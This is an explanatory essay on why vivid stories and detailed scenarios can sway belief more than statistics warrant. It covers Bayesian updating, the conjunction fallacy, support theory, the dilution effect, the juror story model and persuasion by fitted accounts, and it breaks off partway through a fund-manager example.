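# How compelling stories shape belief under uncertainty, and why they can outrun careful analysis

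## What does it mean for a story to outrun analysis?

People often have to form beliefs about things they cannot check or calculate, such as whether a car will last or where an economy is heading. Psychologists and economists have long studied how they do this, and a common conclusion is that a vivid account of one case counts for more than better evidence in a duller form. Freling and colleagues (2014) describe a substantial body of research in which anecdotes overwhelm more reliable statistics. Other studies find the opposite, and part of the disagreement arises because researchers mean different things by "counts for more".

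The field's standard illustration comes from *Popular induction* (Nisbett, Borgida and colleagues, 1982), which asks the reader to imagine choosing between a Volvo and a Saab. In the magazine *Consumer Reports*, experts judge the Volvo mechanically superior, and readers' experience gives it the better repair record, so the buyer decides on the Volvo. Then, at a party, an acquaintance objects that his brother-in-law had a Volvo whose fuel-injection computer failed, followed by the rear end, the transmission and the clutch. After three years, the brother-in-law sold the car for junk.

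Most people feel they would now hesitate, but the acquaintance has added only one car to a survey of several hundred. If 50 of 500 owners in the survey had serious trouble, adding the acquaintance makes it 51 of 501, which raises the rate from 10% to 10.2%.

This is a thought experiment, so it shows what readers expect of themselves but does not measure what people do. Not everyone accepts that hesitating is a mistake. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *The half life of trust*, argues that trust fades each time information changes hands. The buyer does not know whom the magazine asked or how it chose them, whereas the man at the party can answer questions. That is a fair criticism of the survey, but it also applies to the man's story. He is repeating what happened to somebody else, and people seldom talk at parties about cars that gave no trouble. Stafford's argument does show that the right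 response depends on how much the buyer trusts the survey. If the buyer gives it no more weight than reports from ten honest owners, one of whom had trouble, the story raises the estimated chance of trouble from one in ten to two in eleven, about 18%, which is some reason to reconsider.

### Stories, narratives, statistics and scenarios

The brother-in-law's account of his three years with his Volvo is a story. A story describes particular events, their causes and their order in time, and often includes people and motives. The repair rate in *Consumer Reports* is a statistic, a numerical summary of many cases. "Swedish cars last" is a narrative, a general causal account that people use to interpret many facts and form expectations about the future.

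*Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes stories, which are data from which people form beliefs, from narratives, which organize how people interpret data. A listener who believes that Swedish cars last will take the brother-in-law's Volvo for an unlucky exception. Another listener, who believes that carmakers have filled their cars with electronics nobody can repair, will focus on the fuel-injection computer. They form different beliefs from the same story because they interpret it through different narratives.

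Researchers use "narrative" and "story" loosely. Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 10,000 American households and 100 academic experts during a surge in inflation, asking them open-ended questions about why prices were rising. They describe the answers both as narratives and as the stories people tell. They then drew each answer as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, which makes it a narrative in the sense used here. The households' diagrams were less detailed than the experts' and focused more on supply than on demand.

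A scenario is a detailed, step-by-step description of one possible future, such as the buyer imagining that the warranty runs out, the transmission fails that winter and the car is scrapped in the spring. Careful analysis means weighing alternative explanations against all the relevant evidence, including base rates (how common a thing is in general), and stating the uncertainty that remains. To do this, the buyer would ask how often Saabs also fail, whether the brother-in-law drove his Volvo unusually hard, and who answers surveys about repairs.

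Careful analysis therefore involves more than quoting a statistic. A survey that only angry owners answered can mislead as badly as any anecdote, and a good analyst may learn from a single case that a certain part can fail. Experiments that compare "stories" with "statistics" test something narrower than stories against careful analysis, and they define "statistics" differently. One experiment may use a summary of many reviews, while Musolff and colleagues use a single analyst's bare recommendation and note that this departs from the usual meaning of the word.

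### How far should a belief move?

Saying that a story shifted someone's belief too far requires a standard for how far it should have shifted. The usual standard is Bayesian updating, which means revising the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to how much better it predicts the evidence than its rivals do.

Suppose someone gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, then meets evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Picture 100 claims of this kind, of which 30 are true and 70 false. Say the evidence turns up for 40% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. That makes 12 true claims and 14 false ones. Of the 26 claims with such evidence behind them, 12 are true, so the new probability is 12/26, or about 46%. The same calculation is quicker in odds:

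$$\underbrace{\frac{30}{70}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{likelihood ratio}} = \underbrace{\frac{60}{70}}_{\text{new odds}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{60}{130} \approx 46\%$$

The starting figure of 30% is the prior. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

A person who hears this evidence as part of a gripping story and ends at 70% has moved too far, since going from 30% to 70% would take evidence more than five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A person who ends at 35% has moved too little. A story can therefore have a larger effect than a statistic because people overreact to the story or because they underreact to the statistic. Knowing only that the story had the larger effect is not enough to tell which happened.

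A detail that is equally likely under either hypothesis has a likelihood ratio of one. It is nondiagnostic and should leave beliefs unchanged, but people often change them anyway. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) had participants judge which of two suspects was behind a series of thefts, and told them how probable each kind of clue was if one suspect or the other was guilty. After clues that favored neither suspect, participants still changed their stated belief 76.3% of the time. In a version with the same probabilities but with colored balls and urns instead of thefts, the figure was 63.6%. Many participants went back to exactly 50%, discarding what the earlier clues had taught them. So the story encouraged too much doubt here.

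Those experimenters knew the right answer because they had set the probabilities themselves, but real stories come without stated probabilities. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, asked people to guess whether a randomly chosen review of a product was positive. Some participants learned that 4 of 13 sampled reviews were positive. Others learned of one negative review, along with an account of the visit that led to it, in which Justin went to a restaurant where the raw fish looked stale, the sushi fell apart and the waiter was rude.

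The first kind of information is easy to handle. If every share of positive reviews was equally likely at the start, then after $k$ positive reviews out of $n$, the chance that the next one is positive is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. For 4 out of 13, that is 5/15, or 33%. For Justin's single negative rating, leaving out everything about the fish, it is 1/3, also 33%. The estimate from 13 reviews is much more stable, because one more positive review would raise it only to 38%, but would raise the estimate from Justin's rating to 50%.

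The stale fish suggests that the kitchen has a lasting problem that other diners will have met. It should therefore lower the estimate further, but nobody can say by exactly how much. Graeber and colleagues conclude that such stories do not fit into a Bayesian calculation. They avoid this problem by measuring the same people's beliefs twice, a day apart, and looking only at the change. Musolff and colleagues avoid it by having participants learn that a story was about a different company, so that the right revision is exactly zero.

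Under radical uncertainty, people cannot list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities, so nobody can supply even a prior. The effects of a new technology several decades ahead are an example. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2022) proposes that people then use narratives to help them choose. Bayesian updating is much less useful as a standard for judging beliefs in these cases. One can still object that a person's probabilities contradict one another, but can hardly say that a belief moved by twenty points when it should have moved by ten.

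### Four things that "outrun" can mean

A story may seem more probable than it is. Testing for this error requires a right answer, or at least a rule of probability that the judgement breaks. For example, a detailed scenario cannot be more probable than an outcome it includes, so rating it higher is an error whatever the true probabilities are.

Persuasion studies, by contrast, give one group a story and another group statistics, then compare how far attitudes or intentions have shifted straight afterwards. The questions have no right answer, and a story that persuades people of something true has done no harm. Single studies disagree, so much of the argument relies on meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Researchers first convert each result into an effect size, which measures the difference between groups on a common scale, often in standard deviations (the typical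 spread of individual answers). An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is usually considered small. It means that the average person in the more persuaded group is more persuaded than about 58% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

People's beliefs on the day they hear something may also be a poor guide to what they believe later. In the journal version of their study, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) report that statistics moved beliefs more than stories at first, but over the following day the effect of the statistics faded by 73% and that of the stories by 32%. On those averages, a statistic that moves a belief by 20 points has about 5 points of effect left the next day, and a story that moves it by 12 has about 8. A story with more than about 40% of a statistic's initial effect would therefore have the larger effect a day later. The experiment is evidence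 that stories have longer-lasting effects, but not that they persuade more at first. Citing it for "stories beat statistics" without saying when beliefs were measured omits the larger initial effect of statistics.

Finally, a story may spread faster, meaning that more people pass it on or that they pass it on sooner. The evidence for this comes from counts of shares and experiments on retelling, which measure behavior rather than belief. People forward things because they are funny, to mock them, or to ask whether they are true. A widely shared story may therefore have few believers, and most people may accept a dull official figure that hardly anyone shares.

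The four can occur together, which presumably makes their effect on public belief larger. But evidence for one is weak evidence for the others, and the research on each has different strengths. Studies of probability judgement have clear right answers but use artificial settings, while data on sharing come from real life but don't measure belief directly.

### Taleb's narrative fallacy

The best-known popular statement of the idea, Nassim Nicholas Taleb's "narrative fallacy", combines several of these. Taleb, a former options trader, coined the term in *The Black Swan* (2007), a book about rare events with very large consequences. His definition, quoted in LessWrong's *narrative fallacy* entry, describes how hard people find it to look at a series of facts without supplying an explanation that ties them together. Taleb grants that explanations make facts easier to remember, but says an explanation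 does harm when it "increases our impression of understanding" without increasing understanding itself.

Taleb's explanation is that facts with a pattern take up less room in memory, so people look for patterns and, in simplifying the world, come to think it less random than it is. In one of his examples, on the day of Saddam Hussein's capture in December 2003, Bloomberg News reported that US Treasury bonds had risen and attributed the rise to the possibility that the capture might not curb terrorism. Half an hour later the bonds had fallen, and a new headline attributed the fall to the same capture, which had supposedly made riskier assets more attractive. In Bayesian terms, an explanation that would have served equally well for a rise and a fall has a likelihood ratio of one, so a reader learns nothing from it about why the price moved.

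Taleb's idea describes a temptation convincingly, but it is loose as a hypothesis. He applies it both to the habit of forcing a cause onto a sequence of events, as the headlines did, and to the pull of a single anecdote, as when a traveler avoids Central Park because of one murder and ignores the crime figures. The first concerns narratives and the second concerns stories, and a person could be prone to one without the other. His evidence mixes anecdotes with other people's experiments, most of which show that an error can occur, but not how large it usually is, how often it happens outside the laboratory, or whether people who had no narrative would have judged any better.

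The label "narrative fallacy" is also easy to misuse, because almost any explanation that turns out wrong can look like one afterwards, and so can a correct explanation that is well told. Taleb himself applies it more narrowly. He reserves the word "cause" for bold guesses that he presents as guesses and for experimental results, and he thinks narratives work tolerably well where the past tends to repeat itself. Elsewhere he recommends making predictions that could fail and keeping a tally of them.

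## Why does added detail make an account seem more likely?

Every detail in an account is one more thing that has to be true. The conjunction rule states this formally: two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. If $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of B given that A happens, then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

because no probability is greater than one. The rule holds however closely A and B are connected. If A always brings B about, the two sides are equal, and otherwise the combination is less probable.

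The loss adds up over a long scenario. Suppose a scenario has eight steps, each 85% likely provided that the earlier ones have happened. Each step seems safe to assume, but the chance that all eight happen is $0.85^8$, or about 27%. Each step would have to be about 92% likely for the whole scenario to have an even chance. Yet readers often find an outcome easier to believe once somebody has told them how it might happen.

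### An invasion, a flood and a murder

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on people who made forecasts for a living. Their 115 participants were attending a congress on forecasting in Istanbul in July 1982, and many of them used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

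The longer account therefore received more than three times the probability of the shorter one. The real inconsistency is probably larger, since the two governments could have suspended relations over something other than Poland. If half of all suspensions would result from an invasion, then 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension together implies 0.94% for a suspension of any kind, almost seven times what the other forecasters gave.

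Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among 245 students in British Columbia. Half estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and their average was 2.2%. The rest estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%, although California is only one part of North America and earthquakes are only one cause of floods.

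Adding a motive has a similar effect. Another 171 students read about John P., a meek and somewhat secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked four possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. When the finding also said he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% did. He could also have killed out of revenge or in self-defense, so the motive makes the claim narrower. Tversky and Kahneman remark that an attorney who guesses at a motive may make a case more convincing while making it less probable.

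### Why a good cause raises the estimate

According to Tversky and Kahneman, people seldom list all the ways an event could happen. They rely instead on an impression that comes to mind without effort, such as how strongly a cause would produce its effect. An invasion of Poland would have been an excellent reason to break off relations, so a suspension seems quite likely *given* an invasion. The forecasters should have multiplied that probability by the small probability of an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman argue that the higher probability instead serves as an anchor, a starting point that pulls the final estimate toward it.

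To test whether the link between the details matters, researchers asked students about a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. In another version, Mr. F. had had the heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. was over 55. Each claim on its own was as probable as before, but the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and the share of students who made the error fell to 29%.

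A cause also seems to make an account more convincing when readers would not have thought of it themselves. The forecasters in Istanbul gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% to the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. That gap is smaller than the one for Poland. Tversky and Kahneman speculate that a large fall in oil use makes people think of high prices even without a mention of them.

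Some details make an account seem more likely because they fit the person or situation, even though they don't cause anything. In the best-known problem of this kind, Linda is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this representativeness, because people judge probability by resemblance. When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone.

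Tentori and Crupi (2012), in *How the conjunction fallacy is tied to probabilistic confirmation*, defend a different explanation, that people respond to how much the evidence supports a claim. Linda's description makes it much more likely that she is a feminist, and people may report that increase when asked for the resulting probability. On either explanation, the doubtful claim that Linda works in a bank seems more credible alongside the well-supported claim that she is a feminist, even though being a feminist is no reason to think she works in a bank.

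### Did people misread the question?

Some critics think the participants sensibly answered a different question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that in ordinary speech "probable" can mean plausible or credible. Listeners also expect what they hear to be relevant. If the question is mathematical, Linda's description is irrelevant, because the rule gives the answer without it. So participants might reasonably conclude that the experimenter wants to know which statement fits Linda better.

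Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person with limited German. Fifteen of the 18 broke the rule, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical meaning. This is good evidence that many people do not understand "probable" as a statistician would, but weaker evidence about why the students broke the rule. They explained the word only after ranking the statements, so they may have been describing how they had reached their answers.

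Bets get around the problem because they don't depend on how people interpret the word. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones and offered students $25 if the sequence they chose turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence is never the better bet, because it can't appear unless the shorter one does too. But it contains more green, so it seems more typical of the die, and 65% of the students who played for real money chose it. Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, worded their statements to remove the ambiguity and found the error as often with bets as with the usual instructions. The critics are still partly right about Linda, because when Tversky and Kahneman had students choose which statement to bet on, 56%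 made the error, well below 85%.

Asking for a count instead of a percentage makes a bigger difference. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in the health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one, 65% of students gave the combination the higher percentage. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% gave the combination the higher number, and 11% did among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman think that people who picture individual men can see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think the main reason is that "how many" has only a mathematical meaning. When they asked 20 students the Linda problem as a "how many" question, none gave the combination the higher number.

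In these counting studies, each person estimated both the group and the smaller group within it, which makes the overlap easier to notice. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tested what happens when each person estimates only one. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about the answer, so they designed the experiments together and Mellers collected the data. Hertwig also objected that people might take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everybody in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does in an invitation. To try to rule out that reading, they also tested the wording "bank tellers and are feminists".

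The results surprised both sides. In an experiment that also asked about high school teachers, participants given either wording estimated that 25 of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, but that 40 were both bank tellers and feminists. Without the question about teachers, the clearer wording produced no error (22 against 21), while the ambiguous one still did. When participants had to rank and estimate five other groups as well, the error returned with both wordings. Kahneman thought that having something to compare encourages people to judge by resemblance, while a single question leads them to read more carefully.

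*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 1,032 participants and no other groups to compare. On average, participants thought that 10 of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers and that 19 were bank tellers and feminists. The second figure was 20 with the clearer wording, so the ambiguity of "and" made no detectable difference. But the error did not appear for James, a rebellious character from an artistic family. On average, participants thought that 18 of 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15 were Republicans and artists.

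Moro (2009), in *On the nature of the conjunction fallacy*, reviewed the dispute and concluded that the arguments against misunderstanding as the main explanation are stronger. That seems right, but the results for James show that the example matters a lot. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they say the results don't show how common such errors are. Training also helps. On one version of the Linda problem, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82% of students without a background in statistics.

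### When nobody sees both versions

The forecasters in Istanbul saw only one version each, so no forecaster contradicted himself. Hertwig, in his part of the joint paper, warns that comparing separate groups can lead to absurd conclusions. In a 1999 example from the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, one group gave the number 9 a higher rating for size than another group gave 221. Presumably people compared 9 with small numbers and 221 with large ones. This is a serious problem for vague rating scales, but less so for the forecasters, who chose among stated percentages.

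A better defense of the forecasters is that they may have learned something from the scenario. Suppose a crisis over Poland really was the most likely route to a break in relations, and few of them would have thought of it unprompted. Then those who read about it had good reason to give a higher figure, and the others were wrong to estimate the chance of a suspension without considering its most likely cause. The experiment shows that the two averages cannot both be right, but not whether the estimate for the detailed scenario was too high or the estimate for a suspension was too low.

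Tversky and Kahneman reply that people outside the laboratory also usually judge one possibility at a time. A doctor or political analyst considers one possibility without being given the broader one for comparison. In the essay *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, argues that the forecasters, who saw only one version, should have treated the word "and" as a warning and sharply lowered their estimate for the full scenario. He adds that it might also have helped to think of other reasons for a suspension, which would have raised the estimate for the suspension alone.

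### What details reveal about a source

Sometimes a more detailed report does deserve more belief, as the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann describe in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). People usually hear claims from sources they do not fully trust, and what a source says is evidence of how reliable it is.

Suppose a bridge is closed on 10% of days, and a flood is the cause on 90% of those days. Of 2,000 people who phone in about the bridge, half know the facts and half toss a coin for every answer. When asked only whether the bridge is closed, 100 of the informed callers and 500 of the coin-tossers say yes. All 100 informed callers are right, and 50 of the coin-tossers are right by luck, so 150 of the 600 yes answers, or 25%, are correct.

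If every caller is asked both whether the bridge is closed and whether a flood has closed it, 90 informed callers and 250 coin-tossers say yes to both. About 112 of these 340 callers, or 33%, are right on both counts. The longer report is more likely to be true as a whole than the shorter one because a coin-tosser is less likely to produce it. The longer report raises the chance that the caller is informed from 17% to 26%.

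None of this breaks the conjunction rule, which compares two claims given the same evidence. Anyone who hears both answers should assign a probability of about 34% to the bridge being closed for any reason, slightly more than the 33% for closure by a flood. The benefit also depends on uninformed sources choosing their details at random. A skilled liar chooses details that sound right, so they are much weaker evidence of whether he knows anything.

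In *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2011), Andreas Jarvstad and Ulrike Hahn tested whether this idea explains the experimental results. They found that people do judge a source by how likely its statements are. But Bovens and Hartmann's model also predicts that people will make more errors when the statements are attributed to more reliable sources. They did not, and the model fitted their answers poorly. Bovens and Hartmann therefore give a good reason to value detail, but it probably doesn't explain why most people got the Linda problem wrong.

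### Describing more possibilities

Detail can inflate estimates even when nobody joins two claims with "and". Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a general account of this, called support theory, in 1994. In their theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The judged probability of hypothesis A rather than its alternative B is

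$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

where $s$, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. A general description usually brings less to mind than a list of the particular cases it covers. If A covers the cases $A_1$ and $A_2$, then

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

In one of their studies, people estimated a 58% chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Other people estimated 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for all other natural causes, a total of 73%. The inequality sets only an upper limit on the support for the general description, so a single vivid case, such as a flood after a Californian earthquake, can receive more support than floods in general.

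Added detail can also make an event seem less likely. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unusual examples could have this effect. People gave a lower estimate for death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than for death from disease, apparently because the unusual examples distracted them from the common ones.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that added detail also sways experts. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his long study of political experts' forecasts, describes exercises in which experts imagined in detail how various futures for Canada and Japan might come about. As they imagined more of these futures, they assigned higher probabilities, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%.

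Suppose an expert gives three such futures probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. After imagining each in detail, the expert raises them to 65%, 45% and 35%. Each figure may still seem reasonable on its own, but they total 145%. Scaling them back to 100% gives 45%, 31% and 24%, which shifts belief from the most likely future to the others. That is useful if the expert was overconfident at the start and harmful otherwise. Tetlock found the effect strongest among the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big one. Foxes generally made better forecasts, but their openness to other possibilities, usually an advantage, made them easier to sway with scenarios. People often write scenarios, including recent ones about AI, to widen readers' sense of what could happen. Tetlock's results suggest that they succeed even with futures that deserve little attention.

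### Irrelevant details and the dilution effect

Added detail can weaken a justified belief as well as strengthen a poorly supported one. In a 1982 study, the psychologist Henri Zukier had people predict students' grades. They expected high grades from a student who studied 31 hours a week, but lower ones if they also learned how many siblings he had and how often he saw his grandparents. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, because useless information weakens the influence of useful information. The extra facts in such studies may not be useless, however. A participant may assume that the experimenter had a reason to mention the grandparents.

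The theft experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues avoids that difficulty by telling participants the probabilities. Each new clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the real thief, a 30% chance of pointing to the other suspect and a 25% chance of naming neither. The clues that named neither, which included a reward from the mayor and the theft of an antique necklace, still moved people's beliefs.

Another version of the experiment kept the thefts and the suspects but replaced each useless clue with a message that there was no new information. Participants still adjusted their answers 61.7% of the time, about as often as in the version with colored balls and urns. But their average adjustment was only 5 percentage points, compared with 14 after the useless clues and 10 after the urn draws. So people made the large revisions when the story gave them something new to think about, not in response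 to the story alone.

The frequent returns to exactly 50% can waste a lot of evidence. A clue that names a suspect is 1.5 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so three more clues against one suspect than against the other raise an even chance to 77%. A return to 50% discards that evidence. People also didn't seem to recover their old belief when the next useful clue arrived, since their later answers fit better with a fresh start from 50%. In a simulation based on these results, a person who wanted to be 90% sure before acting typically needed 39 clues when useless clues were included, and 28 when "no information" messages replaced the useless clues.

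The comparison with the urns is less certain. People returned to exactly 50% somewhat more often in the story, but the difference was not statistically significant after allowing for how much evidence had built up. Earlier urn experiments also gave conflicting results. Troutman and Shanteau found in 1977 that uninformative draws moved people toward 50%, while LaBella and Koehler found in 2004 that people who updated step by step mostly ignored such draws.

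Albertazzi and colleagues do not know why people chose exactly 50%. The payment rule may have played a part, because an answer of 50% earned 75 of the 100 possible points whoever was guilty. That guarantee is attractive to someone who has begun to doubt whether the stated odds cover everything in the story. They suggest that, outside the laboratory, a person who wants to delay a conclusion could exploit the effect by supplying true but irrelevant details, which would pass a fact-check.

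## Why does the account that fits every fact win, even when it is false?

The clues in the theft experiment arrived one at a time, with their probabilities. Jurors, investors and voters more often face many facts at once, without probabilities, and tend to accept whichever account best explains them together. That is sensible up to a point, but it ignores how probable the account was beforehand, and a false account can fit very well if somebody built it to fit.

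### How jurors turn evidence into a story

Evidence in a criminal trial can take days to hear. Witnesses describe events out of order, often nobody saw the crucial moment, and one statement may mean little without several others. According to the Open University's *Jury decision making*, the story model is the most popular psychological theory of how jurors cope. *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) divides it into three steps.

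First, the juror builds a causal story of what happened. The juror draws on the testimony, knowledge of similar events, and expectations about what any story contains, such as an event that sets things off, a goal, an action and its consequences. These expectations help the juror notice gaps and fill them by inference. If witnesses establish that two men quarreled in the afternoon and that one came back at night with a knife, a juror may infer that he was angry and had planned an attack.

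Next, the juror learns the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions. Each verdict has its own conditions for the person's identity, state of mind, circumstances and actions. The juror then looks for the verdict whose conditions best match the story. In a self-defense case, for instance, a juror may have to decide whether being "pinned against a wall" counts as being "unable to escape". If the story does not satisfy every condition of a guilty verdict beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit.

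A story's coverage, coherence and uniqueness determine how readily jurors accept it and how sure of it they feel. Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. Coherence combines consistency (the story does not contradict itself), plausibility (its events resemble things the juror knows to happen) and completeness (it has all its parts). Uniqueness means that no other coherent story is available, and a juror who finds two will be unsure of both.

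Plausibility depends on what a juror has lived through. Hastie (2008), in *What's the story?*, suggests this is why Black and white Americans reacted so differently to the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial. The defense claimed that a racist detective had planted evidence, and Black Americans found this believable because they knew many more stories of police misconduct than white Americans did. This is a hypothesis about one case, but it shows how two groups can hear the same evidence and disagree without either being careless.

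A coherent story can still be improbable, because each uncertain detail a juror adds to complete it lowers the probability that the whole story is true (the conjunction rule). In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington also conclude that jurors give too little weight to witnesses' credibility and the strength of each inference.

The story even affects how jurors read the law. In one case, a defendant could claim self-defense only if he had exhausted all means of avoiding combat. Jurors often misread this instruction. They imagined what he could have done before the fight and decided that he had lost the right to defend himself because he should never have been there. When Hastie had 20 students think aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages, 15 relied mainly on a chronological story, and only one fully considered every condition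 in the judge's instructions.

### Does the story come before the verdict?

In Pennington and Hastie's early interviews, mock jurors who reached different verdicts told different stories about the same evidence, although they understood the possible verdicts in much the same way. In a later memory test, participants tended to "recognize" sentences that belonged to their own story, including some that had never appeared in the evidence. Neither result shows that the story caused the verdict, because a juror could choose a verdict on instinct and then make up a story to justify it.

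To find out, Pennington and Hastie made one side's story easier to construct and checked whether the verdicts changed. They used a real case in which, as the blog OnFiction recounts, a man named Johnson had killed a man named Caldwell. The prosecution called it murder and the defense called it self-defense. Each of 130 students listened to a recording of 100 statements, 50 from each side, with the prosecution always first. In "story order", a side's statements followed the sequence of the original events. In "witness order", they followed the sequence in which witnesses had given them at the trial. The share of students who voted guilty was:

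| | Defense in story order | Defense in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Every student heard the same statements, yet the guilty rate ranged from 31% to 78%. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 32 students, so each percentage is uncertain by roughly 17 points either way. Chance could easily explain the difference between 59% and 63%, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference between 31% and 78%.

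One result fits the theory less well. Students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident in their verdicts, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this. If uniqueness matters as they propose, hearing two good stories should have made students less confident.

In experiments published in 1992, Pennington and Hastie found that story order did not influence people by helping them remember more of the evidence. Participants remembered it equally well however easy the story was to construct. When participants gave a single judgment at the end of the case, the story model described their judgments better than Bayesian updating did. When they were asked after each block of evidence, they instead adjusted their previous answer up or down. Asking for a running judgment therefore seems to make people rely less on a story, although they still don't update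 their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires.

These studies cover individual jurors' verdicts before deliberation, mostly in ordinary criminal cases. Hastie and Pennington note that they had not studied extremely violent or politically charged trials, and that a few mock jurors did not seem to go through all the steps.

### Hearing only one side

A story is most likely to seem like the only plausible one when nobody has told the other side. People often know they have heard only one side, as when a friend describes their divorce. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether people allow for the side they haven't heard.

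The participants read about legal disputes and predicted how many of 20 jurors had favored the plaintiff. In one dispute, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after its manager had him handcuffed for trespassing. All participants received the basic facts. Some also read one side's arguments, which added no facts. The researchers repeatedly reminded this group that the jurors had read both sides' arguments.

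The first experiment had 137 students. Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. When another 203 students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from about three votes to five.

Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Those who had seen one side should have given wider ranges, because they had to guess the missing arguments as well as the jurors' reactions. Instead, their ranges were narrower, at 10.4 votes compared with 11.1 for those who had seen both sides. The gap was the same size in the video experiment, at 7.9 compared with 8.6. People were therefore slightly more confident after hearing less, but the bias in their predictions was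 the larger problem.

Brenner and colleagues think that confidence depends mainly on how consistent the available information is, and one side's arguments rarely conflict with one another. In their experiment with 149 students, half first rated whether the other side's arguments would probably be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This rating reduced the gap between the one-sided groups from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker, which suggests that the students who weren't asked had neglected it rather than thought poorly of it.

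People can also persuade themselves. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviews experiments in which people who were asked to explain or imagine a possibility became more confident that it was true. He argues that people do this task by temporarily assuming that the possibility is true and asking how well it would account for the evidence. This assumption changes how they interpret evidence and what information they look for, and it leads them to neglect the alternatives. Someone who explains why a couple might divorce will notice the couple's arguments, although couples who stay together argue too. The same process may partly explain why Tetlock's experts gave higher probabilities to futures that they had imagined in detail.

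### Choosing an account by fit alone

Koehler's explanation implies that people ask how probable the evidence would be if the account were true, and then treat the answer as if it told them how probable the account is. The economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, built a formal theory on a similar assumption. In their theory, a persuader cannot change or hide the facts but can offer an account of how they came about. The listener prefers account A to account B if

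$$\Pr(\text{facts} \mid A) \ge \Pr(\text{facts} \mid B)$$

This probability is the account's fit. If an account leaves something open, such as an entrepreneur's success rate, the listener averages the probability over the values they thought possible beforehand.

Suppose an investment fund misses its target for two years and then meets it for two years. One account is that the results are pure chance, with even odds each year. Another is that a new manager took over after the second year and fixed the fund, raising its chance of success from 10% to 90%. On the second account, each of the four results had a 90% chance of turning out as it did:

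$$\text{pure chance: } \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 0.06 \qquad\qquad \text{new manager: } 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

The story about the manager fits more than ten times as well. A listener who looks only at fit adopts it and expects a 90% chance of success next year.

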